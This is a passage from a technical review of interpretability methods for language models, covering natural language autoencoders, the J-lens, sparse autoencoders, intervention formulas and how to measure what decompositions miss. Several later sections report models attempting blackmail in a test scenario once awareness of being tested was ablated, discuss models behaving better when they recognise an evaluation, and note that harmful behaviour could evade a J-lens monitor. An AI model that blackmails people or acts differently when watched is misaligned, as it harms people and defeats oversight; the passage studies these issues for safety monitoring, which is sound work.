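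Descriptions can also identify an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev. The system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, which Chalnev took as evidence that the two models could communicate, not that the descriptions were good. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also criticizes the use of reconstruction as the criterion.

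More training does not reliably fix these problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. In the Qwen2.5-7B experiment, the share of plausible claims in the normal NLA fell from 21% to 7.6%. Lek and colleagues saw false claims and writing faults increase as reconstruction improved on three open models. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 steps, but two then declined, including the score for the test on the period of a book.

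Changing the reward looks more promising. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 training steps in which a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Accuracy rose substantially, and little else got worse except the detection of concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. But using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. Lek and colleagues give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and reward descriptions that help it remove the noise. Their method, Flow-NLA, kept most of the useful information and limited the growth in false claims.

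Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the oracle lens makes up fewer details than an NLA because the lens's reconstructor can't adapt to the oracle, but they did not measure this. Suppose an NLA's verbalizer writes "King Jungjong" whenever a text concerns Korean history. The reconstructor can learn that the phrase just means Korean history, so the phrase lowers the reconstruction error even when the text never mentions the king. In the oracle lens, the phrase has a fixed vector, and the oracle is rewarded for using it only if that vector helps rebuild the activation. This protection is incomplete because a wrong phrase can have nearly the same vector as the right one. For example, the negative totals in the bug test had the right sign but the wrong amount.

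A template lens only ranks the entries on its list, so it can't produce a phrase that isn't there. It can still rank the wrong entry first, especially if the right one is missing. This kind of error is easier to study than an invented phrase, because a researcher can run the same template on thousands of unrelated texts and count how often it responds.

Comparing a free-form description with the text can check a claim that the text mentions a king, but not a claim that the model suspects it is being tested. The accuracy figures above are therefore weak evidence about claims of the second kind, which are usually the reason for using an NLA. Such a claim is best treated as a hypothesis until a different method, such as a search of the training data or an intervention on the activation, supports it.

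## Changing components to test whether the model uses them

A readable component may play no part in what the model does next. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish and then carried out one of several tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readouts about equally often in every task. The researchers then swapped the J-lens component for "Spanish" with the one for "French" at the tokens of the question. The model named French as the passage's language, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages.

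Presumably the model represents the language in more than one place. Suppose a Spanish passage sets two numbers in the activation to 1, and the layers that compute the next word use only the second. A classifier trained on the first number would identify the language perfectly, but changing that number would not affect the next word.

SAE latents can have the same problem. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino studied a latent in Qwen3.6-27B that separates things the model knows about from things it doesn't, with a score of 0.814, where guessing gives 0.5. But steering with several latents made the model hallucinate and did not match its confidence to its knowledge.

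### Four interventions and their formulas

An intervention changes the activation h during a run. In the formulas below, v is a direction of length 1 and v·h is its dot product with h.

Steering adds a chosen amount α of the direction, or subtracts it if α is negative:

h_new = h + αv

Projecting out, also called ablation, removes whatever amount of the direction is there, so that the new dot product with v is zero:

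h_new = h − (v·h)v

A swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts. Put their directions side by side as the columns of a matrix V. The pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the pair of coefficients c that best rebuilds the activation from these two directions. Writing c_swapped for the same two numbers in reverse order,

c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c)

Clamping holds coefficients at their values from an ordinary run, c_clean, while the researcher changes something else:

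h_new = h + V(c_clean − V⁺h)

Clamping a concept's coefficient, which means holding it fixed, is useful because later layers can rebuild the concept from other information. If an intervention stops working under the clamp, its effect must have passed through that coefficient.

For a small example of a swap, suppose that "spider" has the direction (1, 0, 0), "ant" has (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (2.3, 0.4, 3). The dot products are 2.3 and 1.7, but "ant" scores highly mainly because the two directions overlap. The pseudoinverse gives coefficients of 2 and 0.5:

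(2.3, 0.4, 3) = 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 3)

After the swap, the activation is

0.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 3) = (1.7, 1.6, 3)

The last number belongs to neither concept and stays the same. Using the dot products as coefficients would move only 0.6 from "spider" to "ant", leaving 1.4 of "spider" and 1.1 of "ant", so "spider" would still be larger. Similarly, projecting "spider" out of the original activation gives (0, 0.4, 3), which has the side effect of lowering the dot product with "ant" from 1.7 to 0.32.

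### Swapping an unspoken step

Gurnee and colleagues swapped the J-lens components for "spider" and "ant" while Sonnet 4.5 processed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, the answer for the new concept ranked first after the swap in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

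They also used interventions to compare the lenses. On the two-step questions, projecting out the J-lens vector for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as projecting out the logit lens's or tuned lens's vector. Swaps along J-lens vectors also succeeded more often on all three models. This is better evidence for the J-lens than its readout scores are, because a lens could score well by finding directions that the model ignores. (For words of several tokens, swaps along template vectors worked where J-lens swaps did not.)

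How often a swap works depends heavily on the subject. In another experiment, the researchers applied one swap, such as France for China, to several questions about the same thing, such as its capital, language and continent. They ran 48 trials each for countries, months, animals and number words. Swaps of countries gave the right new answer in 42 trials, and swaps of number words in none. Swaps of months and animals gave it in 34 of their 96 trials combined, with a higher success rate for months. Doubling the size of the change raised the total number of successes from 76 to 101 out of 192.

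Most of the failures occurred where the activation contained little of the original concept's J-lens vector before the swap. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them along directions that differ from the J-lens vectors. A failed swap doesn't show which is true, so it is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

Swapping numbers can work in other cases, such as the earlier sum, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, this time on Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers replaced the intermediate value 42 with 63, the answer 70 (63 + 7) became much more likely. Replacing 21 with 63 did the same for 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The effect of inserting 63 depended on which value it replaced, which is hard to explain unless later layers calculate with the inserted value.

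### Splitting a concept into two parts

These results show that J-lens vectors affect the output, but other directions for the same concept might affect it just as much. To check, Gurnee and colleagues found a vector for each concept without using the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model replied to the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into a J-space component, made of up to 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component typically contained only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

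In the test, the model picked an item from a category, such as sports, and then named it. A swap counted as successful if the new item was among the five most likely next tokens. A second version used 90 two-step questions. The researchers built a vector for each intermediate concept by averaging activations from other prompts that imply it. In this version, the J-space component accounted for 10–15% of the variance, and a swap counted as successful only if the new answer ranked first.

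| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coefficients clamped | 0% | 6% |

In the naming test, the small J-space component is clearly more effective than the remainder, but this result is weakened because the researchers scaled all the changes to the same size. In a concept vector of length 1, the J-space component has a length of about 0.25 and the remainder about 0.97, so the scaling makes the J-space component nearly four times larger relative to the remainder than it was. The test therefore measures the effect per unit of length rather than each part's contribution in an ordinary run.

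The clamp was applied at every layer, including the last few, where a J-lens vector nearly matches the word's row in the unembedding. Clamping the vector's coefficient there probably holds down the word's score directly, which makes the 0% result less surprising. The two-step questions avoid this problem because the clamp covers the intermediate concept and the model has to output something else. The drop from 28% to 6% on those questions is therefore more convincing than the 0% result.

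### Removing the strongest J-lens components

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the J-space as a whole. At each token position, they projected out the ten J-lens vectors with the highest readings, over a light, medium or heavy range of layers. They left in the vectors for any word among the ten most likely next tokens in a run without ablation, so that the ablation wouldn't simply stop the model from giving its answer. Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, while predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

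Gurnee and colleagues then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks. Its performance barely changed on five, even under heavy ablation: answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment and judging grammar. On seven others, it fell well below that of the smaller, unablated Haiku 4.5: decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, recalling trivia, answering two-step questions, translating and writing sonnets. The last two tasks used the same school maths problems, and the model did much better under ablation when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing the steps down means the model doesn't have to hold them in the J-space.

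Damage of any kind might hurt the more demanding tasks first, so the experiment needs a control. The researchers ran one on the two-step questions and ordinary text, removing random directions over the medium range of layers. The control is fair only if it changes the activation by as much as the real ablation does. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, ten random directions contain on average 0.2% of an activation's squared length, so removing them would leave the activation almost unchanged.

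The researchers did match the size of the control changes to that of the ablation in a related test, where the models described their own stream of consciousness. Ablating the J-space sharply reduced language about experience, while the control changes left it near its usual level. Matching the sizes on all fourteen tasks would be the best way to separate the role of the J-space from general damage.

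### Which rival explanations the swaps exclude

In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Neel Nanda finds the causal evidence persuasive, mainly because of the swaps on intermediate steps. The main rival explanation for these swaps is that a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might never identify France as a separate step. It could combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" to reach Paris directly, and swapping France for China would then work because it changes the Frenchness. A simpler version is that the vectors for "France" and "Paris" are similar, so swapping one partly swaps the other.

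Under both explanations, swapping the answer should start to work at the same depth as swapping the country. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which Nanda takes as evidence against both explanations. Nanda also sees no good alternative explanation for some of the less factual examples. In one, swapping the planned rhyme word from "fight" to "light" also changed the word before it from "coming" to "morning".

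Nanda found the multilingual results less convincing. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", swapping the vectors for the English words "big" and "bigger" for those of "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". But English and Chinese words with the same meaning may have similar vectors, in which case the swap would work even if the model did not use English as an intermediate step.

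Nanda's team repeated several experiments on Qwen3.6-27B with new prompts. Reading and swapping both worked on the multilingual questions, and reading also worked on typos. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because of experimental error or because Qwen is a weaker model. On factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and involved pairs like France and Paris. The rival explanation could therefore still be right for those questions on Qwen, even if it is wrong for Sonnet.

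The team also found that Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" ranked highly when Qwen read ambiguous text. Given the prompt "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally recognised the pun, but it gave nutritional advice when the team subtracted those tokens' vectors. Projecting the vectors out instead had little effect.

This difference would be expected if a J-lens vector only roughly matches the model's own direction, because strong negative steering can then remove a concept that ablation only weakens. Suppose the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.7 and the concept has strength 1. Projecting out the J-lens vector removes 0.49 of the concept and leaves 0.51. Subtracting 1.43 times the vector removes the concept completely, but it also adds an error of length 1.02, about as large as the concept itself, in an unrelated direction.

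### The "gcd" example

In later work on the same model, the team studied lowest common multiples (LCMs). One way to compute the LCM of two numbers is to multiply them and divide by their greatest common divisor (gcd). "gcd" appeared in the J-lens readouts on every LCM question the team tried, although the prompts never mentioned it. But the J-lens vector for "gcd" had no causal role, so the readouts alone don't show that Qwen uses this method.

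The team then looked for the value of the gcd in the activations. For each value, they averaged the activations at the last token of 20 prompts whose numbers had that gcd, and subtracted the overall average. They used the pseudoinverse formula to swap these vectors. For 27 and 90, the gcd is 9 and the LCM is 27 × 90 / 9 = 270. After they replaced the vector for 9 with the vector for 3, Qwen could answer 810, which is 27 × 90 / 3.

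A vector that only pushed towards larger numbers would be unlikely to produce exactly 810, so this is good evidence that Qwen's method involves, at least partly, dividing by the gcd. The word in the readout was a useful clue to this method, even though the model was not using the word's direction.

### Testing whether a direction is special to the model

All of these tests need a task in which the concept matters. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) proposes a test that can use any text. It relies on the argument that, to compute reliably in superposition, a model should suppress the false readings that overlapping directions cause while still responding to real concepts. The model should therefore react more strongly to a change along one concept's direction than to an equally large change that mixes two concepts' directions.

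They take an activation h from an early layer and rotate it by an angle θ towards a direction d, keeping its length the same:

h_new = cos θ × h + sin θ × |h| × d

Here d has length 1 and is perpendicular to h. They then measure how far this moves the activation in the second-to-last layer. Small rotations have almost no effect, so the researchers look for the angle at which the movement passes a threshold. They find it for each of two directions alone and then for mixtures. Let x be the amount of the first direction in a mixture that just reaches the threshold, as a fraction of the amount needed when it is used alone, and let y be the same for the second. They fit the exponent p in

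xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p is 2, the model responds equally to pure directions and mixtures, once the researchers have allowed for its sensitivity to each direction. For "wealth" and "gender" in Gemma 2 9B, p was 2.4. If the model is equally sensitive to both directions, an even mixture then has to be 6% larger than a pure change to have the same effect, so the test has to detect quite small differences.

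| Directions in Gemma 2 9B | Median p |
|---|---|
| Differences between matched sets of prompts | 2.30 |
| The most active SAE latents | 2.19 |
| Directions chosen to have large effects (MELBO) | 2.16 |
| Differences between random sets of activations | 2.02 |
| Random directions | 2.02 |
| Directions of greatest variance | 1.97 |

Differences between random activations are the best control because they differ from the matched differences only in lacking a shared concept. The result for matched prompts also held in five other models. In a small artificial network with known concepts, p was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

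The test can reject a direction but can't confirm one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with a high p and found some that did not otherwise behave like concepts.

Ferreira da Silva reports applying the test to 100 pairs of J-lens vectors for Chinese words at layer 36 of Qwen3.6-27B. By this measure, the J-lens vectors did not match directions that the model treats as special, whereas differences between matched prompts did. English words were hard to test because their J-lens vectors overlapped too much. The result made the researchers trust the J-lens less. It also made them trust their own test less, because the J-lens otherwise seems to work.

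Both results could be right. As in the happy cat example, the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the one the concept adds. A J-lens vector that only partly matches the model's own direction could work in a swap and still have a p close to 2. Running the test on words whose swaps are known to work would help settle this, since the 200 Chinese words were chosen for low overlap.

### How interventions mislead

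The most common problem is steering too strongly. Small changes often have no effect, so researchers tend to increase the strength until the output changes, but a large enough push in almost any direction will change it. Nanda's team searched for the strongest steering at which Qwen still wrote coherently, and repeated the search for each vector. A random vector needs its own search too, or the comparison will favour the vector the researcher tuned. It also helps to report results for the whole range of strengths. AxBench, where prompts steered better than SAEs, tests how well a method controls a model. The aim here is to test whether the model uses a component, and a weak but specific effect can be good evidence of that even if it's no good for control.

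An intervention can also produce an activation that ordinary text never produces. In the spider example, doubling the swap leaves −1 of "spider" and 3.5 of "ant", and ordinary text may never produce a negative amount of "spider". If a concept lies on a curve, moving the activation in a straight line can also take it off the curve. The output then shows how the model responds to an unusual activation, which may have little to do with how it normally works.

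One remedy is to build the change from real activations, which makes the resulting activation more likely to be normal but doesn't guarantee it. For the arithmetic example on Opus 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues took the average activation for prompts in which the intermediate value was some other number, and subtracted the average for prompts in which it was 21. Adding this difference changed the answer at around layer 71 (on the 0–100 scale), about where the J-lens first ranked 21 at the top. The matching change for 42 worked at around layer 79. Nanda considers this strong support because the vectors did not come from the J-lens.

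The third problem is that an intervention may just make the model say a word, or stop it from saying one. In the earlier blackmail test, Gurnee and colleagues projected out Sonnet 4.5's J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. They conclude that awareness of the test had been restraining the model. Nanda suggests that the ablation may simply keep the model from writing those words, and a model that hasn't written "this is a test" will continue differently.

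In about 52 of the unchanged runs, the model never mentioned a test, and it didn't attempt blackmail in any of these. The 7% rate seen after the ablation would have produced about four attempts. This suggests that the ablation did more than stop the model from mentioning a test, but the numbers are small, and these runs may differ from the rest in other ways.

A better test uses a task where the concept should make its own word less likely. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that implied a country without naming it, such as by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name a country that the sentence was not describing. When they projected out the "France" vector between layers 38 and 54, the model wrongly answered "France" about five times as often, but it could still name the country almost as well when asked directly. Projecting out a different country's vector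 had a much smaller effect. If the "France" vector at those layers only pushed the model to say "France", removing it would have made the mistake rarer. Between layers 75 and 92, removing it did make the word less likely in both tasks, so the same J-lens word can have different roles at different depths.

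## Measuring what a decomposition leaves out

Interventions test the components that a method lists. They don't test the rest of the activation, which for some methods is most of it. Anyone who reports a decomposition should also report four things about the remainder:

1. its share of the variance
2. how much worse the model performs when it runs on with only the rebuilt activation
3. what a probe can still read from the remainder
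4. what a second method finds there

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that published figures for what a decomposition leaves out have different denominators. Some are shares of variance, some are shares of the paths in a graph of the model's computation, and some are shares of prompts that a judge assessed. A figure of 30% on one scale is therefore not comparable with 30% on another.

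### The share of variance

Some papers divide the squared error by the squared length of the activations instead of their variance; *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) states that it does this. The choice can make a large difference. Suppose the mean activation has a squared length of 9 and the activations have a variance of 1 around it, so their average squared length is 10. A method that always returns the mean then explains 90% by the squared-length formula (1 − 1/10) and 0% by the usual one.

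A few tokens can also determine the score. In the same paper, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the SAEs' error at layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B. Leaving such tokens out changed the score by less than 0.03 on every other model. It's best to report the score both with and without these tokens.

A small remainder doesn't show that the components are right, as the tests on artificial data by Korznikov and colleagues showed.

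### The loss in performance

Suppose a model's next word is always "yes", "no", "oui" or "non", each equally often. The first number in its activation is 10 for French and −10 for English. The second is 1 for "yes" and "oui" and −1 for "no" and "non". The variances are 100 and 1, so a decomposition that rebuilds only the first number explains 99% of the variance.

The usual measure of performance is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next word. Suppose p is 0.97 when the activation is intact. If only the activation's first number is kept, the model can pick the language but has to split its probability between two words. If zeros replace the whole activation, the model has to split its probability between all four words.

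| Activation | Variance explained | p | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Rebuilt | 99% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Zeros | 0% | 0.25 | 1.39 |

Researchers often convert the result to a scale from 0 (no better than zeros) to 1 (as good as the intact activation):

loss recovered = (1.39 − 0.69) / (1.39 − 0.03) = 0.51

The missing 1% of the variance therefore accounts for almost half of what the activation contributes to the prediction.

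Loss recovered can also make a bad result look good, because replacing a whole activation with zeros usually ruins a model. If the loss is 2.5 normally and 11 with zeros, an SAE that recovers 97% gives a loss of about 2.76. That increase means the probability of the right word typically falls by more than a fifth. Reporting the raw losses avoids this problem.

In real models too, an SAE that explains more variance can be worse at preserving the model's performance. *ReSAE* (2026) first subtracts the part of each layer's activation that a linear map can predict from an earlier layer, then trains an SAE on what is left. On Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained 78–86% of the variance in the original activations, less than ordinary SAEs did. But when the researchers replaced the activations at several layers at once with the SAEs' reconstructions, the model's loss was lower with the new SAEs.

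A rise in the loss doesn't prove that the remainder contains missing concepts, since any large enough change to an activation raises the loss. Gurnee (2024) found that SAE errors raised it more than random changes of the same size, and called the errors pathological. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that in two follow-up studies the effect disappeared when the random changes pointed along the difference between two real activations. The control to use is therefore a change of that kind, matched in size to the remainder.

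### Probing the remainder

To check whether a decomposition has lost a concept, a researcher can train the same probe on the full activation, the rebuilt activation and the remainder. If the probe does as well on the rebuilt activation as on the full one, the decomposition has kept the concept, even if the remainder also contains it.

The remainder may contain a concept because the SAE's coefficients are slightly too small. Engels and colleagues found that reconstructions by Gemma Scope's SAEs were about 10% shorter than the activations. If an SAE rebuilds 0.9 of a concept that has strength 1, the remainder contains the other 0.1, and a probe can read the concept as accurately from the remainder as from the reconstruction if nothing else interferes.

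A probe that fails to find a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. Shi and colleagues describe two rare concepts, with strengths x and y, that point in opposite directions along a single dimension, so the activation is x − y. The best linear readout explains only half the variance of each concept. Setting negative values to zero recovers x almost perfectly, because the two concepts rarely occur together. A linear probe would therefore miss much of the information that a later layer could use.

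Another check, which needs no labels, uses Dorrell's theory in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, which describes the patterns an optimal dictionary can leave in the remainder. On computer code, SAEs trained on web text left patterns that the theory rules out for an optimal dictionary, at every size for which the paper reports the test. This suggests that training on code would have changed their latents, so their remainders on code partly result from the training text.

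### The "dark matter" of sparse autoencoders

In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that the error of their SAEs fell towards a level above zero as they added latents. They suspected that activations contain something that a sparse sum can't represent. Engels and colleagues then used published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B to directly study the part of the activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct, which they called dark matter.

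Their main test fitted a linear map to predict the remainder from the full activation. Suppose an SAE has no latent for "tax law". The remainder then contains the whole tax-law component, and a linear map can extract it from the activation. But if the SAE has the latent and drops it whenever the concept is weak, the remainder depends on whether the concept's strength is above a cutoff, which no linear map can reproduce. The share of the remainder that a linear map predicts is therefore a rough guide to how much of it consists of directions the SAE hasn't learned.

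The linear map predicted about half of the variance in the SAE error, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. Shrinkage can't explain this, because the predicted part had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation. As the SAEs got wider, the linear part of the error fell, but in the middle layers the nonlinear part stayed about the same size at a fixed L0. If this trend continues, adding latents will never remove the nonlinear part.

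Engels and colleagues also compared the two parts by training a new SAE on each. The SAE for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained and the one for the nonlinear part 59%, and labels for the first SAE were about 5 percentage points more accurate. These small differences only weakly support the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned concepts. Adding each part back to the reconstruction improved the model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear part also affects the model's performance.

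The encoder isn't the main cause of the error either. Replacing it with gradient pursuit at the same L0 reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The nonlinear part did shrink when L0 rose, as expected if some of it consists of weak concepts that a limited number of latents can't cover.

The study also found that large and small SAEs have high reconstruction error on mostly the same tokens. A small SAE can therefore show which passages a larger one will probably reconstruct badly.

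*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated the linear test on Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. These SAEs left a smaller remainder than Gemma Scope's general SAEs, and a linear map could predict less of it. Some of the general SAEs' dark matter evidently consisted of ordinary directions that they had no room for. Training on text from the field of interest can recover these directions, but the remainder is then more nonlinear, and nobody has yet shown what it represents.

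### How much lies outside the J-space

The J-space leaves a far larger remainder. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, about 25 J-lens vectors explained at most 10 percentage points more variance than the same number of random directions.

This is an excess over a control, so it doesn't mean that the remainder is 90% of the variance. In a hypothetical case where random directions explain 8% of the variance and J-lens vectors explain 16%, the excess is 8 percentage points and the remainder is 84%. A report should give both the excess and the remainder.

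Gurnee and colleagues used SAEs to find out what the rest contains. They passed each latent's direction through the J-lens and calculated the excess kurtosis of the resulting token scores. This statistic is near 0 when the scores form a bell curve and large when a few tokens score far above the others. A high value means the latent's direction lines up with a few J-lens vectors.

| What the latent responds to | Excess kurtosis | Top J-lens words |
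|---|---|---|
| Numeric limits and ranges | 20.9 | "limits", "Limit", "limit" |
| The variable in a loop that counts down | 0.3 | unrelated |
| The first digit of a page range in a citation | 0.5 | unrelated |
| Section headers in academic papers | 0.3 | unrelated |

They set aside latents that mainly predict the next token, which also score highly. About 15% of the whole dictionary then counted as aligned with the J-space at the layer where this share was largest. The lowest-scoring latents mostly concerned syntax and bookkeeping, like the last three in the table. Processing text requires such information, but a model's output rarely needs to mention it.

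The 15% is a share of latents, not concepts, and the SAE's faults affect it. If an SAE splits one unaligned syntactic concept into ten latents but keeps the aligned concept "limit" as one, the aligned share is 1 in 11 instead of 1 in 2. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a latent may combine a part inside the J-space with a part outside it. An abstract concept with no single-token name may spread its score over many tokens and so count as outside. Any concept missing from both the SAE and the J-lens can't appear in the comparison. The experiment is good evidence that much of what an SAE finds lies outside the J-space, but the 15% could be too high or too low.

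Even so, one imperfect method can correct another. The passages that most strongly activated one latent covered neutron capture, a conference on graph algorithms and a measurement of the Hubble constant, which would suggest the label "technical writing". But its top J-lens words included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". When the researchers suppressed the latent during the blackmail test, the model said in 10 of 50 runs that the scenario was a test, down from 28. This supports the J-lens label because neither the passages nor the lens alone could have shown the effect.

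Gurnee and colleagues also used attribution graphs to measure the remainder's role in particular computations. These graphs trace how components at one layer contribute to later components and to the output. Most of the influence on the output passed through the remainder. In the graph for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 appeared already computed, with some input from "seventeen" but none from 4. Swapping the J-lens vectors for 4 or 17 had almost no effect on the answer. The model therefore seems to do the first addition outside the J-space, or at least along directions that the vectors for number words don't match.

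### Information the model uses without naming it

The most direct way to show that a readout misses information is to find a task the model can't do without that information. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 continue passages with lines of roughly equal length. The model broke its own lines at about the right place, which requires some record of length, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens readouts. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared at 20 positions and the model answered 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties then changed the answer to 65. The same swap had no effect on the line breaks, but this adds little evidence because there were hardly any number components to swap. The pattern held across eleven passages.

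Gurnee and colleagues call computations of this kind automatic, and suggest that they run in dedicated circuits that don't need the J-space. This matters for safety monitoring because, as they acknowledge, a harmful behaviour that training has reinforced often enough might also become automatic and leave no trace in the J-lens. No one can yet predict which tasks will use the J-space.

A second experiment separated a property's name from the property itself. The researchers showed the model a piece of JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. While it read the code, they measured the J-lens score for words such as "python" and the output of a probe for Python code. They built the probe from the difference between average activations on real examples, then removed its J-space component. They did the same for verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters, with 24 texts each.

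The instruction typically raised the J-lens score by several standard deviations but moved the probe by no more than about one. Text that actually had the property moved the probe by three to six. A sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. Someone using only the J-lens would have concluded that the model was processing JavaScript as Python and had not detected the past tense.

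The probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In a related test, the model had to continue passages that required a particular tense, dialect or part of speech. It did so correctly every time, although the property's name appeared in the J-lens at few or no positions. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that the model uses grammatical information even when the name for it is mostly or entirely absent from the J-lens, though they don't show that the model uses the direction the probe found.

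The logit lens may also miss what a function vector does. *Steerable but Not Decodable*, from April 2026, built a function vector for each of 12 tasks, such as forming plurals, on six models. Each vector is the average activation after 15 correct examples of a task minus the average after 15 incorrect ones. Adding it to the activations makes the model do the task without any examples. On one version of Gemma 2 9B, the plural vector worked on every test item. But applying the logit lens to the vectors themselves gave incoherent top words, even for vectors with over 90% accuracy.

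The paper also tested whether the logit lens could decode the right answer from the activations before steering. Steering counted as successful if accuracy was above 10%, and decoding did if the answer was among the lens's top ten tokens more than 10% of the time at some layer. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 10 could be steered but not decoded, and 3 could be decoded but not steered. In the other 59, both methods succeeded or both failed.

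These results are less surprising than they look. A plural vector probably acts as an instruction to form a plural, which later layers carry out, so it need not resemble any particular word. It also worked best at layers 2 to 8, where the logit lens is least reliable. The two success rates also measure different things, because steering counted as a success if the right answer appeared anywhere in a short output, usually five tokens, while the lens read a single position. The study is good evidence that a direction can control a model without pointing towards any word, but weaker evidence that the answers themselves are hidden. It didn't test the J-lens.

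### What a list of components can't show

A decomposition can miss something even when its remainder is zero. Suppose an activation represents "a red cube and a blue ball" as

red + cube + blue + ball

The activation for "a blue cube and a red ball" is then the same sum. A list of the four components is complete in both cases but doesn't show which colour goes with which object. Researchers call this the binding problem. A model that can answer questions about the two scenes must keep the pairing somewhere, perhaps in directions for "red cube" and "blue ball", or in activations at different token positions.

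Gurnee and colleagues recognise this limit in the J-lens. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider has the legs or that there are eight of them. The reader infers those connections, usually from the prompt, and may get them wrong. In a safety audit, "user", "deceive" and "model" could mean that the model plans to deceive the user or that it suspects the user of deceiving it. To distinguish these cases, a researcher needs a test that changes who does what but keeps the concepts the same.

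The J-lens gives noisy readouts in early layers, but this doesn't show that those layers lack concepts. A report should list the layers a method can't read rather than count them as empty.

### Detecting awareness of being tested

Evaluation awareness is a good test of how much these gaps matter. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it otherwise would, and may not mention the test. Gurnee and colleagues built a simple detector from the J-lens. Its score is the average log probability of "fictional" and "simulation" minus the average for 100 unrelated words, over layers 38 to 92.

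The researchers compared the J-lens with a detector based on natural language autoencoders (NLAs), in which a language model judges whether an NLA's description indicates that the model under study thinks it is being tested. The NLA detector flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6. They then used the J-lens to score those 198 positions and 594 unflagged ones. The AUC was 0.853, so a flagged position had a higher J-lens score than an unflagged one in about 85% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

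An AUC of 0.853 is still too low for finding something so rare. A threshold that caught two-thirds of the flagged positions might also catch 15% of the others. Over all 94,000 positions, that would mean about 130 hits and 14,000 false alarms.

More importantly, the figure measures agreement between two detectors, neither of which is known to be right. Both read the same model's activations, so they can make the same mistake. In a conversation about novels, an NLA might mention fiction and the J-lens might show "fictional", and the two would agree that the model suspected a test when it did not.

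Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran further checks. When they rewrote test prompts to look like real use, the average J-lens score fell on all eleven sets they tried, and the drop was significant on eight. Steering the model towards or away from awareness of being tested moved the score in the expected direction on all six sets. Both results suggest that the score responds to something relevant. But the comparison with real use was less convincing, because 6 of 16 evaluations scored no higher than ordinary Claude.ai conversations.

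The same difficulty affected a test in which an automated auditor judged 18 claims about what a model was thinking in six transcripts. The J-lens did about as well as NLAs on four transcripts and worse on two, but the answers counted as correct came from an earlier study that used NLAs. In one transcript, the NLAs indicated that the model took the user to be Russian before any clue appeared, while the J-lens showed no sign of this. The J-lens lost points for this difference, although the NLAs may have been wrong.

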